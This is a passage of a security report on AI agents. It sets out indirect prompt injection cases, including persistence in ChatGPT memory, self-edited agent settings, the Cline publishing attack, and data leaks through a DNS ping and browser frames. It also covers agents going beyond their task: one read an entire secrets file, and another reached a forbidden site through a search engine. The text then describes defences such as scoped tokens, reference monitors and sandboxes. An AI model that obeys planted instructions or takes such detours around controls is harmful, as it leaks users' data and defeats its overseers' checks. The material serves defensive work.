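The doctored invoice stays in the context window of the mail assistant described earlier only until the session ends. An attacker can make the invoice's instructions last longer by getting the agent to save them somewhere it will read again.

In 2024, Rehberger demonstrated that hostile content could make ChatGPT save an attacker's instructions in its memory, a feature that stores notes about the user and supplies them to the model in later conversations. ChatGPT would then keep leaking what the user typed in those conversations. The attacker had to reach the user only once, and removing the original page would not remove the saved note. The note also no longer looked like outside text, because it came from the user's own account and appeared in a part of the context that normally holds her preferences.

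Agents can also store instructions in their settings. Amp, a coding agent made by Sourcegraph, could edit its own configuration file. An injection could add commands to the list that Amp ran without asking, or connect it to a server the attacker controlled. The altered settings would have remained in force even if Amp had ignored every later injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes preventing agents from changing such files and requiring human approval for any edit. Unlike many defences against injection, this one does not depend on recognising an attack. It is practical because an agent rarely needs to change its own permissions to do its work.

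In the Cline case, the cache remained after each run of the triage agent, and a separate job with more authority read from it. The design had seemed to rule out persistence because the agent's machine disappeared when the run ended.

When an agent can publish software, an attack on it can affect people who don't use the agent. Cline's altered command-line program reached people who had never seen the issue in which the attack probably began. The attack could have been much worse, because the credentials exposed to the release job could also publish Cline's editor extension, for which Khan cites Cline's figure of five million installations. An editor extension can often reach the source code and private keys on a developer's computer, and many editors install updates automatically. The developers had replaced those credentials by the time the attacker published the altered package.

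Hostile instructions might eventually spread without an attacker directing each step. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic and EPFL, a Swiss university, simulated six coding agents working together. Each agent had an editable file of standing instructions that carried over between sessions, and text planted in one agent's file could spread to the others. The article does not describe an outbreak among real agents.

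### The principles that eleven attacks violated

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks and identifies the security principles each one violated. Besides the ChatGPT, Cursor, Operator, Amp, DeepSeek and terminal cases, the eleven include two attacks on Devin. One exposed Devin's files through the testing tool, and the other got Devin to send out secrets stored in its environment. In an attack called AI ClickFix, a web page got an agent to copy a command from the page and run it in a terminal. The paper also covers a 2024 attack on Microsoft Copilot, a predecessor of EchoLeak, in which the user had to click a link containing hidden data.

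The paper's written discussion includes three violations that its table omits: one of least privilege in the ChatGPT memory attack, and two in the Cursor attack, of complete mediation and tamper resistance.

| Principle | Attacks in the paper's table | Including the discussion | Attacks that violated it include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 | All eleven |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 | Both Devin attacks, AI ClickFix, Copilot, Cursor, ChatGPT memory |
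| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 | DeepSeek, the terminal attack, Copilot, Cursor |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | 3 | Amp, Cursor |
| Human weak link | 2 | 2 | AI ClickFix |

Secure information flow means that data moves only where a policy permits, and that untrusted data does not influence protected actions. All eleven cases violated this principle, as any set of indirect prompt injections would, because every such attack lets a stranger's text influence what an agent does. A defence aimed at information flow would therefore be relevant to all eleven.

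The figure for least privilege is more useful to a defender, because an injection does not automatically violate that principle. In more than half the cases, the agent had access that its task did not require. The true share may be higher, because the paper lists only an information flow violation for the Operator attack. The user had asked that agent to look into a GitHub issue, but it could also open a settings page on an unrelated site. An agent limited to GitHub could not have reached the details on that page.

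These counts do not show how common each weakness is in agents generally. The researchers chose the eleven attacks, all demonstrations, as representative examples. Ten come from Rehberger's blog, so they reflect the products and techniques that interested him. EchoLeak is not among the eleven, but it would fit the pattern because the Teams service provided a route around a check that was supposed to cover every image.

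### Evidence of criminal use

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on the public web. Its researchers scanned pages from Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages, for known injection patterns. SecurityWeek reports that they then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. There were many false positives because articles and research papers about prompt injection often contain examples of it.

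The genuine injections included pranks, attempts to influence search results, text meant to keep agents away from a site, and attempts to steal data or destroy files. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's assessment that most came from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking and did not use the advanced methods in recent research. Some pages tried to make an assistant delete all the files on its user's computer, but Google thought these simple attempts were unlikely to work. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

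The search could have missed the more serious attacks. Google left social media for a separate study, and the public web archive it searched does not contain private email, which the EchoLeak attack used. Searching for known patterns also works best on text that openly addresses an AI system, whereas the EchoLeak email read like instructions to an employee. Google's results are good evidence that crude injections are common on the open web, but they only weakly support the conclusion that sophisticated ones are rare elsewhere.

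More recent reports describe criminals preparing to attack agents. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint found injection tools for sale on closed criminal forums in July, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also described criminals developing such tools to target agents. An advertisement does not prove that a tool works or that anyone has used it successfully. But at $150 a month, a buyer who gained $500 from each successful attack would need only one every three months to cover the subscription.

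Other criminals have published pages aimed at agents. According to ThreatCluster's *Zscaler AI Manipulation Campaigns Exploit Indirect Prompt Injection Techniques*, the security company Zscaler found two such campaigns. One disguised a payment scam as technical documentation, so that an agent following the instructions would send money to the attacker. The other used a web address resembling that of a real cryptocurrency platform and tried to make agents rank the fake site highly. These were attempts at fraud rather than research demonstrations, but they do not show that any agent paid.

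Confirmed losses are therefore much smaller than might be expected from the demonstrations. Of the four cases reconstructed here, only Cline involved an unauthorised attacker who caused real damage: a stolen publishing credential, about 4,000 downloads of an altered package and the work of cleaning up. Prompt injection probably played a role in that case, but this has not been proven. No theft of money or customer data has been confirmed in any of the four cases.

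The absence of confirmed thefts is only moderately reassuring, because a victim might not notice one. Ransomware victims receive a demand for payment, but an employee whose data was stolen through an attack like EchoLeak would see an ordinary answer with a broken image, and Copilot would not name the email that caused it. Microsoft could look for signs of misuse because it ran the servers involved. A smaller firm whose agent posts a private detail in a public comment may have only a record of a valid request from its own account.

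## Limiting and tracing the credentials an agent uses

If the mail assistant forwards the bank correspondence while logged in as the office manager, the mail server's log records the message as hers. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece about US government systems, notes that a log may show investigators that an employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee did it, an agent did it for her, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. The administrator also can't shut off the assistant without locking the manager out of her mail.

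Security engineers have standard ways to tell programs apart and restrict their credentials, and most of these work for agents too. These methods make a credential harder to steal and reduce what anyone can access with it, but they do not detect misuse within the credential's scope, such as the forwarding request.

### A separate identity for the agent

The firm gives the assistant its own identity by registering it as a separate account, naming a person responsible for it and issuing it a credential. The manager then authorises that account to act for her without sharing her password. The log now records that the assistant sent a message on her behalf. The administrator can suspend the assistant without suspending the manager's account, or give it fewer rights than the manager has.

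Firms have long given programs their own accounts, but Surapani and colleagues point out that such an account normally belongs to a stable program with a fixed set of resources. An agent approved to read a calendar can later gain access to email or payments when somebody connects another tool, even if its code stays the same. They therefore want a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool or a tool's description changes. They also separate suspending or retiring an agent from deleting its record, because investigators may need the record later. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) likewise treats agents as distinct identities with their own lifecycle.

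A register only covers agents that someone enters in it. Employees can set up an agent with their own keys, and the services it uses then receive a generic key with no owner. Surapani and colleagues warn that burdensome registration encourages employees to do this. Consumer services have even less control. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on agent identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that a business may be unable to tell an agent from a person if the customer has given the agent her password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, is in the early stages of developing authenticators for agents.

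In the invoice attack, the log could accurately record that the assistant sent the message on the manager's behalf. That entry would keep the investigator from suspecting her, but it would not mention the supplier's invoice.

### Three grants for the mail assistant

Surapani and colleagues observe that an ordinary OAuth scope such as `email.send` does not specify the task, the permitted recipients or the documents involved. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request a more specific permission, such as making one payment of a stated amount to a stated account. A firm can use the extension only with services that support that level of detail.

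Suppose the manager asks the assistant to list today's invoices and their due dates, and the firm can choose among three grants for this request. Under each grant, the assistant can still open web pages.

| Grant | What the token permits | What a successful injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Full mailbox | Search, read, send, delete and change settings | Forward the bank correspondence; write to customers as the manager with a new account number; pass on password-reset codes that arrive by mail; delete the traces; add a rule that forwards all future mail |
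| Read-only plus drafts | Search and read everything, write drafts | Find the bank correspondence or a reset code and leak it through a web address; leave a draft with a false account number for the manager to send |
| One folder for ten minutes | Read today's invoices | Leak those invoices through a web address |

Under every grant, the injection can also make the assistant report a false due date or account number.

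The full grant can cause harm beyond the mailbox. Many websites let people reset a password by email, so an attacker who gets the assistant to pass on a reset code can take over the manager's accounts on those sites. A forwarding rule also keeps working after the token expires, because the mail server applies the rule.

Switching to read-only access plus drafts prevents the assistant from sending anything through the mail server. That protects customers from messages the manager has not seen, provided she reads the drafts before sending them. It protects her own correspondence much less, because the assistant can still read all of it and could leak it by opening a public web page. Opening the page requires no credential, so mailbox permissions cannot restrict it. Some services may combine drafting and sending in one permission, in which case the firm needs other software to block sending.

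The folder grant is much safer. If the mailbox holds 40,000 messages and the folder holds 12, an attacker can reach only those 12. The ten-minute limit matters less during an attack, since the assistant can read and leak a dozen invoices in seconds, but it prevents the assistant from using the same token to read tomorrow's invoices.

An assistant that can only open today's folder can't compare an invoice with the supplier's earlier ones, which is one way to detect an altered account number. Something also has to put the invoices in the folder without being open to manipulation itself. The conventional mail filter could do this using its list of suppliers, although it would miss an invoice from a new supplier.

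A grant that matches the task must be created when the task begins, which engineers call just-in-time provisioning. The agent then needs a way to request a credential when it doesn't yet have one. Surapani and colleagues address this with two credentials. The first, a bootstrap credential, only identifies the program making the request and gives no access to mail. The system issues the second, which permits the action, after checking the user, the policy and the proposed call. A thief who obtained only the bootstrap credential would still have to get past that check.

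Deriving the right permissions from an ordinary sentence is harder. Surapani and colleagues describe PAuth, a research system that breaks a request into parts and works out the permissions each part needs. They caution that there is often more than one way to divide a request, and that a manipulated prompt may contain requests for more than the user intended. As with capabilities, the system should therefore set the permissions before the assistant opens any mail.

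Even when each scope is well chosen, an agent can reveal too much by combining what it reads. Similarly, someone can learn one employee's salary from a database that releases only totals by asking for the department's total with her and then without her. Surapani and colleagues compare this with an assistant that is allowed to read a calendar, a location history, emails and contacts, each for a good reason. Together, these sources may reveal a relationship that none of them shows alone. Checking each tool's scope separately does not prevent this, and Surapani and colleagues find no settled method for limiting it.

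### Making stolen tokens less useful

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. NIST notes that people often leave tokens and API keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Giving tokens a short lifetime reduces this risk. If the assistant's token expires after five minutes, someone who finds it in last month's log cannot use it.

Automated thieves can often use a stolen token before it expires, even if it lasts only five minutes. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six machines that stole 53 planted credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, from decoy servers over six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, they tried to use the credential on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. A five-minute token stolen at a random moment in its life would still be valid ten seconds later about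 97% of the time.

A token's expiry time is also a poor guide to whether the agent should still have access, because the token may outlast the task or expire halfway through it. Surapani and colleagues add that a call that is appropriate as the first step of a task may be inappropriate as the fiftieth, after several agents have handled the work. They would limit the number of uses as well as the duration, and revoke the authority when the task ends.

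Binding a token to its holder also makes theft less useful. In a protocol called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the program creates a pair of keys, one private and one public, and the authorisation server ties the token to the public key. With each request, the program sends a short statement of the operation, address and time, signed with the private key. The service checks the signature before it accepts the token. A thief who copied only the token from a log cannot sign the statement, so he cannot use the token. NIST expects this to prevent many kinds of token theft, whether the user is a person or a program.

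Binding a token to a key does not stop the doctored-invoice attack, because the genuine harness signs the forwarding request. It may also fail to prevent theft if a coding agent can read the private key file, since an injection can then make the agent send the key along with the token. Keeping the key in separate hardware prevents copying, but an attacker can still use the hardware to sign requests for as long as they control the agent.

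### Secrets in the context window

Agents can expose secrets without an attacker. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports an incident that the security company NordLayer says its monitoring product found. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review software changes, and the project's instructions directed the assistant to a file containing a GitLab access token. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service.

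Once, when the assistant was working in a new copy of the project that lacked the file, it instead printed all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials. This account comes from a vendor whose product detects such problems, and TechRadar names neither the customer nor the assistant. The behaviour is plausible, though, because the task required one token from that file and nothing prevented the assistant from reading the rest.

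A team at the security company Dragos, led by HD Moore, tested what can happen to secrets after they leave the user's computer. Between July and November 2026, the team sent AI services nearly two million prompts containing false credentials and web addresses that no legitimate system would use. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, the team sent each secret only once, to one provider, so anyone who used it must have obtained that prompt, and Moore could tell which provider had received it.

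Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the results included signs that attackers had broken into at least three companies that host AI models. In the worst case, they took a couple of hundred AWS keys, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. They checked whether the keys opened file storage or other stores of secrets, and tried to activate AI models. They also added their own users to the test accounts to keep their access, as UA.News reports. A short token lifetime would not have removed those users, so a credential that can create other credentials needs especially tight limits.

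Moore also found that providers had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model processed them. He infers that somebody was copying traffic where it entered the providers' systems. A setting that stops the provider from storing prompts would not protect against such copying.

Some prompts leaked without a break-in. Many customers use a router, a service that forwards each request to one of several hosting companies, often the cheapest. Resellers that receive requests through a router could read and keep the prompts through ordinary logging. Between July and October, systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret web addresses in more than half of the requests sent to its models. The share was about two thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or "Zero Data Retention".

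After Dragos published its findings on 19 November, the router company OpenRouter removed three hosting companies without naming them. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter also withdrew 125 endpoints from its zero-retention option, some as a precaution, until they pass tests. The company said the breach had not involved its own systems.

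Moore's findings show that a password in a prompt may pass through companies the user has never heard of. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* rightly cautions that the study does not show that every AI provider discloses prompts. Moore advises customers who cannot run a model on their own machines to deal directly with a major provider and avoid a router's standard pool. Software can remove text in known key formats before a prompt leaves the firm, but Network Security Magazine warns that it will miss secrets that do not look like keys. It may miss an ordinary password in a configuration file, for example.

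A credential broker avoids the problem by keeping the secret out of the context window. The model proposes a call that names the service and the operation but not the secret. The broker, a separate program, adds the credential and sends the request to the service. The mail assistant's harness already handles its token this way. Coding agents need a broker more, because they run commands on a machine where keys may be stored in files and environment variables. With a broker, NordLayer's customer could have let the assistant use GitLab without opening the file.

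The broker has to meet some conditions to work:

- It must attach each secret only to requests for the service it belongs to. Otherwise an injection could direct a request to the attacker's server, and the broker would deliver the secret there.
- It must run where the agent cannot read its memory or files.
- It must remove any secret that a service returns in its reply, such as a newly created API key.

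A second incident in NordLayer's account illustrates the last condition. A company had restricted an AI assistant's connection to Confluence, its internal documentation site. An employee asked the assistant whether creating an API token would provide another way in, and it confirmed that it would. The incident involved no prompt injection, and the employee may only have wanted to save time. The company had restricted one connection but had not stopped the employee's account from issuing a credential for another.

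A broker that meets all these conditions stops the model from revealing the mail token, but it will still attach the token to the request that forwards the bank correspondence.

### How authority widens along a chain of agents

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents. If the mail assistant gives its own token to a finance agent, the services the finance agent calls cannot tell the two apart. Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, solves this. The finance agent presents the token it received to the authorisation server and proves its own identity. The server then issues a new token, which can name the manager as the user and the finance agent as the program acting for her. The server can also narrow the new token's scope or limit it to one service.

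A token of this kind records a relationship, but somebody still has to decide how much authority it should carry. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may act for several people within a single task, so it may not even be clear whose name should go on the token.

Surapani and colleagues use what they call a principal hierarchy to follow authority through such a chain. A principal is a party whose authority a system can represent, limit and audit. They distinguish five layers:

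- Layer 0 is the person who asks for the task or whose data it concerns. All legitimate authority starts here.
- Layer 1 is the operator, the organisation that sets up the agent, chooses its tools and supplies its credentials.
- Layer 2 is the main agent, which interprets the request and divides up the work.
- Layer 3 consists of the agents to which the main agent delegates parts of the task.
- Layer 4 consists of the tools and services that carry out the operations.

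Authority should stay the same or shrink as it moves down the layers. Text moves in both directions, because the inbox in Layer 4 is a resource the agent needs permission to open and also where the attacker's message arrives. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend keeping two records, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where each piece of content came from.

The example of the invoice summary that ends in an unauthorised payment shows how an agent's authority can grow when it delegates a task. The read-only restriction from Layer 0 is lost between Layers 2 and 3, when the main agent passes the payment request to a finance agent. If the operator had given the finance agent a payment credential for its regular work, the main agent could have payments made by asking the finance agent, even though nobody gave the main agent that right.

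The remedy is to limit each request to the permissions that every stage of the chain allows:

$$A_{\text{effective}} = A_{\text{task}} \cap A_{\text{main agent}} \cap A_{\text{finance agent}}$$

In the example, the task permits only reading, while the finance agent may read and pay. The intersection contains only reading, so the service should refuse the payment. The first set has to be what the user permitted for this task, not everything she may do. If the office manager can pay invoices herself and the system used her full permissions as the first set, a main agent that also had them could still pass on the payment request.

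Surapani and colleagues point to macaroons, a kind of token that can carry such restrictions from one agent to the next. Any holder of a macaroon can add a restriction, but nobody further along can remove it. The service starts with a secret key k and computes a code from k and the token's identifier. Each restriction c_i then changes the code:

$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(k, \text{id}), \qquad s_i = \text{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

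HMAC is a function whose output nobody can feasibly compute without the key, the first value in the brackets. The main agent adds "read only" as c_1, computes s_1, and gives the finance agent the restriction and s_1, but not s_0. The finance agent can't remove the restriction without s_0, but it can add its own, such as a time limit. The service has k, so it can recompute the whole sequence and check that the request satisfies every restriction.

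Macaroons work only if the service understands the restrictions. If the main agent's model decides which restrictions to add, it does so after reading the hostile invoice and may leave one out, so the harness should add them before the agent reads any mail. The finance agent may also ignore the macaroon and use its own payment credential. The payment service can prevent that only by refusing any request without evidence of the whole chain.

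Surapani and colleagues consider a check by the service, based on both the agent and the user, the closest available arrangement to complete mediation. But agents, identity providers and services would first have to agree on common formats. This is harder when a chain crosses companies, since each may define permissions differently and learn late that another has revoked one. Several recent proposals preserve the chain and narrow it at each step. The review describes this approach as a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

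### NIST's ten tenets

NIST has been trying to establish which existing standards agents can use. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The NCCoE used it to ask the public basic questions, such as how AI agents differ from other software agents and from microservices, and received about 650 responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity work, said at a conference that standards are normally much more mature when the centre begins a project like this. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* also reports his impression that respondents disagreed over whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, with more in favour of adapting.

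In the August post, Galluzzo and Bill Fisher agree with that majority. They argue that firms rushing to deploy agents are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have spent decades correcting. People share passwords with agents, give them long-lived keys and broad access, and run them under a local user's account. NIST also warns against asking people for so many approvals that they stop reading the requests. Galluzzo and Fisher say firms can already issue narrowly scoped tokens that work for only one service. They also mention Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would carry the context of an authorisation along a chain of calls so that the authorisation narrows with each delegation. In September NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

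The second post appeared on 27 October. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, written with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE, sets out ten tenets for such systems. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises their combined requirements:

- Each agent has an identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and traceable to whoever started it.
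- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- What an agent may do is kept separate from what it decides to attempt.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent cannot alter, shows its actions.

The requirement to separate permission from decision goes further than conventional identity management, which has mostly assumed that a program attempts what its programmer intended. According to Biometric Update, NIST thinks that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions. On that view, no credential control described here would be enough alone.

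NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. It plans to test commercial products in its laboratory and publish a practice guide with working examples. This does not contradict the more confident August post. Firms can already buy products that issue short-lived, narrow tokens and bind them to their holders, so NIST is right that many have no good excuse for giving an agent a permanent key.

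In their mid-October guidance on incidents, NIST and two US security agencies advised developers to monitor the model, harness, host machine and network while training and testing agents. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this list omits identities, OAuth grants and API tokens, through which a deployed agent acts. The omission is understandable because the guidance is mainly for developers, but a firm whose agent has leaked something would need records of those identities, grants and tokens, which the agent does not write itself.

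The largest technical gap is in specifying the purpose of a task. Surapani and colleagues find no widely adopted vocabulary for stating what a person approved in a form that a service can enforce. A token could carry the manager's exact words, "List the invoices that came in today and say when each is due", but the mail server would still need software to decide whether those words permit forwarding a message to an outside address.

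## Checking and confining each action outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses a reference monitor outside the model to decide whether a request for due dates permits forwarding a message. Although the model receives the manager's exact words, it has also read the invoice, which could sway its decision. The model therefore only proposes each action, and ordinary code with fixed rules allows or refuses it.

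Designers who take this position assume nothing about the model's behaviour. Their security argument should hold whether an attacker has manipulated the model, the model has made a mistake, or its training has left it with unintended aims. The monitor must also withstand the model itself, just as the core of an operating system must withstand any request from a hostile program. If the monitor stops a prohibited action in time, no security failure has occurred.

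*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes what can happen without a monitor. In the customer-service tests it discusses, the company's rules exist only in a document that the model is told to follow. If the model breaks those rules by canceling a non-refundable booking, the booking tool carries out the call because it is well formed, and no tool reports an error.

### One tool call through the monitor

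Suppose the assistant has read the doctored invoice and proposes to send the bank correspondence to the address in its small type. The harness passes the call to the monitor before any component attaches the manager's token to it.

1. The monitor parses the call and puts its arguments into a standard form. It refuses calls with missing or malformed fields, and it reduces each recipient to a bare address so that a familiar display name cannot disguise a stranger.
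2. It collects the facts that the policy refers to, such as whether the recipient is in the firm's address book. It has to look these up itself. If the call had a field for its purpose, the model could fill in "requested by the manager". Surapani and colleagues warn that a decision may otherwise rest on information from the very model that the monitor is supposed to govern.
3. It compares the call and the facts with the policy, then allows, refuses or alters the call. For example, it could turn a message into a draft.
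4. If it allows the call, the credential broker attaches the token and sends exactly what the monitor checked. If it refuses, the harness tells the model, which may try something else.

The monitor does not have to detect the injection. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that the policy is outside the context window, so an attacker's text cannot make the monitor ignore it.

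Surapani and colleagues compare six places for such a check and recommend combining several. A check near the model, such as one in the harness, can use the manager's request and the history of the task, but an agent that can run commands may find another way to reach the service. A check at the service is much harder to bypass, but the service can often identify only the credential's owner.

### A policy for the mail assistant

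An administrator could give the assistant this simplified standing policy:

```
refuse anything not listed below
allow search_mail, read_mail    if the mailbox is the manager's
allow reply_to_manager
allow send_mail                 if every recipient is in the address book
allow open_page                 if the site is on the approved list
```

The address in the small type is not in the address book, so the monitor blocks the assistant from sending the bank correspondence there. This works no matter how persuasive the invoice is, as long as the assistant has no tool that can add an address to the book.

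The policy also blocks some legitimate work. If the manager tells the assistant to answer every supplier who has asked about a late payment, and one of them wrote for the first time last week, the monitor blocks that reply.

The monitor also permits some attacks. An attacker who has broken into a known supplier's mailbox can send the invoice from there and ask the agent to send the bank correspondence to the supplier's usual address. That address is in the address book, so the monitor allows the message, and the attacker can read it in the supplier's mailbox.

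The administrator could instead let the assistant write to anyone who has written to the manager. The assistant could then answer the new supplier, but also the attacker, who has written to her too. But a stricter rule can also backfire. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* reports from field testing that if policies are too narrow, the agent loses so much of its usefulness that developers switch the protection off entirely.

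### Sandboxes and network allow-lists

An agent that can run commands might bypass the monitor and contact the mail server directly. A sandbox makes this harder by limiting the files, processes and network connections that the agent and any program it starts can use. The operating system enforces these limits, whatever command the model writes. For example, a coding agent confined to one project's directory cannot read cloud credentials stored elsewhere on the developer's computer.

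Surapani and colleagues drew up seven requirements for authorising agents and rated ten families of mechanisms against them. Within its own scope, sandboxing fully meets the requirement to enforce limits while the agent runs, but it does not address the other six. For example, a sandbox can stop an agent from deleting the computer's files but has no way to check whether the manager wanted an email sent.

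A network allow-list lets the sandbox connect only to named destinations. It would prevent the assistant from leaking mail through a URL on the attacker's server, which it could do even with a read-only token. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls, so a coding agent needs an allow-list even if a monitor checks its other tools.

How well the list works depends on how well its author knows what each entry can do. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that might send data out, but it ran `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds, without asking. Rehberger's DNS leak used that command.

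### When the monitor receives only clicks

The mail assistant's tools have meaningful names, so a rule can refer to sending mail, but a browser agent mostly clicks and types. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *ceLLMate* that a rule allowing clicks at one screen position and forbidding them at another makes no sense, because a click at the same position can do something different on every page.

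Forbidding a particular tool call is not much better. In the attack on OpenAI's Operator, the agent took the user's details from the news site Hacker News. When the researchers forbade another browser agent to navigate there, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

Conventional systems have this gap between rule and action too, but they usually have a layer where a rule makes sense. An operating system can control which files a program opens, and Android can control which apps use the camera. Meng and colleagues look for a similar layer in HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website. A click that changes something on a site normally produces such a request, and a particular request to GitLab means "add a key for logging in to this account" whichever button triggered it.

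Their browser extension relies on a map, ideally published by each website's developers, that explains what each security-relevant request means. A policy can then allow an Amazon order only if the total is at most $50. The total may not be in the request, so the extension reads it from the page. An agent could raise the quantity and check out before the page updates, so the researchers also slow down rapid changes. The extension blocked the injection attacks in the WASP benchmark and increased response times by 7.25% to 15%.

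This approach needs a lot of cooperation from websites. The researchers mapped 51 GitLab operations by hand. If a site's map is incomplete or wrong, the missing operations get no more protection than they have today.

### Limits on which websites an agent can use

Google has built a coarser restriction into Chrome that does not require a map of every site. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a gating function that decides which origins are relevant to each task. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and can read, click and type on pages from read-writable ones. Chrome does not show the model frames from any other origin, such as an embedded advertisement. When the model writes a web address itself, a fixed check restricts it to known public addresses, which should block an address with a stolen password added to the end.

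The first version tracked only the read-writable origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026 (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*). In their attack, a malicious page contains a frame from a sensitive site and an instruction to include the frame's contents when summarising the page. The agent then puts the summary into a form that automatically submits to the attacker.

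The attack worked in full on ChatGPT Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for it, so only the agent's resistance to injection protected the other site's data. Chrome's result may be due to the missing read-only set, the part of the design that hides frames. Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger protection but more limited agents.

In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) still describes limiting agents to relevant sites as one of Chrome's main protections, but does not say whether Google has added the read-only set. Even the full design would not stop an agent from leaking data between two sites that the task requires. In the tests where agents carried bank and pharmacy details into a form, the user had asked for work on both sites, so the design would have treated both as relevant and let the agent write to the form.

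### Tasks that arrive as a sentence

The mail assistant's standing policy has to cover every task the manager might set, so it allows sending mail even when she asks only for a list. A policy for that one task would not allow sending, but nobody can write it until she types the request.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines what a correct translation of her request would be. Let N be the instructions in natural language and P the formal policy. They must agree about every action a in every state s that the system can reach:

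$$N \text{ permits } a \text{ in } s \iff P \text{ permits } a \text{ in } s$$

No program can check this with certainty, because the left side depends on how somebody reads a sentence. Some instructions also use words the system has no definition for. The system can enforce "Do not share anything sensitive" only after somebody decides which messages are sensitive, and the answer may differ between a colleague and a customer.

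Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the context window when a user adds a second request, before deriving the new policy. This keeps the attacker's text out of the decision, but it also erases what the agent has learned so far.

Few systems adapt their policies in this way. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed the available mechanisms and found four research papers, and no production systems, in which a system creates or rewrites policies during a task. It also found that deterministic engines enforce the rules developers write, while rules written by end users usually remain instructions that the model is asked to obey. This leaves the manager, who knows best what she meant, with the weakest means of enforcing it.

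### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

A rule that allows any purchase of up to $50 also allows two purchases of $49. If the limit on each action is L and the agent can act n times, the policy permits a total of up to nL. Meng and colleagues count matching requests, so a policy can allow one purchase under $50 and refuse the next. A bank could limit the total instead. Either way, the monitor has to keep a record of earlier actions, but the arithmetic is simple.

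Limiting what an agent can infer by combining permitted sources is harder. In their September 2026 survey, Surapani and colleagues call this the least satisfied of their seven requirements. Of the ten families of mechanisms, eight do not address it and two address it partly. They found no mechanism in the literature they reviewed that sets a task-specific limit on the total information an agent may use. They think such a limit will require a new kind of reasoning about sequences of actions, not an improvement to an existing product.

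A firm can still test dangerous combinations that it knows about. OpenAI recommends testing tools together as well as alone, since an agent that can both read private data and send messages could leak that data. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also records which messages, tool results and approvals influenced each proposed action. If labels follow the data, a rule can block an email that depends on a secret file, even if the agent is allowed to read the file and send email. However, this requires someone to have marked the file as secret, so the rule would miss a sensitive conclusion drawn from several unmarked sources.

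### Policies written by a model

Since nobody can write the policy in advance, a model could write it from the user's request and a monitor could then enforce it. This makes the system flexible and keeps enforcement deterministic. But *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness", since a monitor enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a right one.

Measured error rates are high when models write access rules. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026), a model translated 372 statements about who may do what into Rego, a language for access rules. A policy counted as correct if it compiled, passed a style check, and granted and refused access correctly in tests. With a single prompt, the model succeeded for 15.3% of the statements. A longer procedure that split each statement into parts,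 checked these against the organisation's own terms, and tested and repaired the code raised the success rate to 50.3%.

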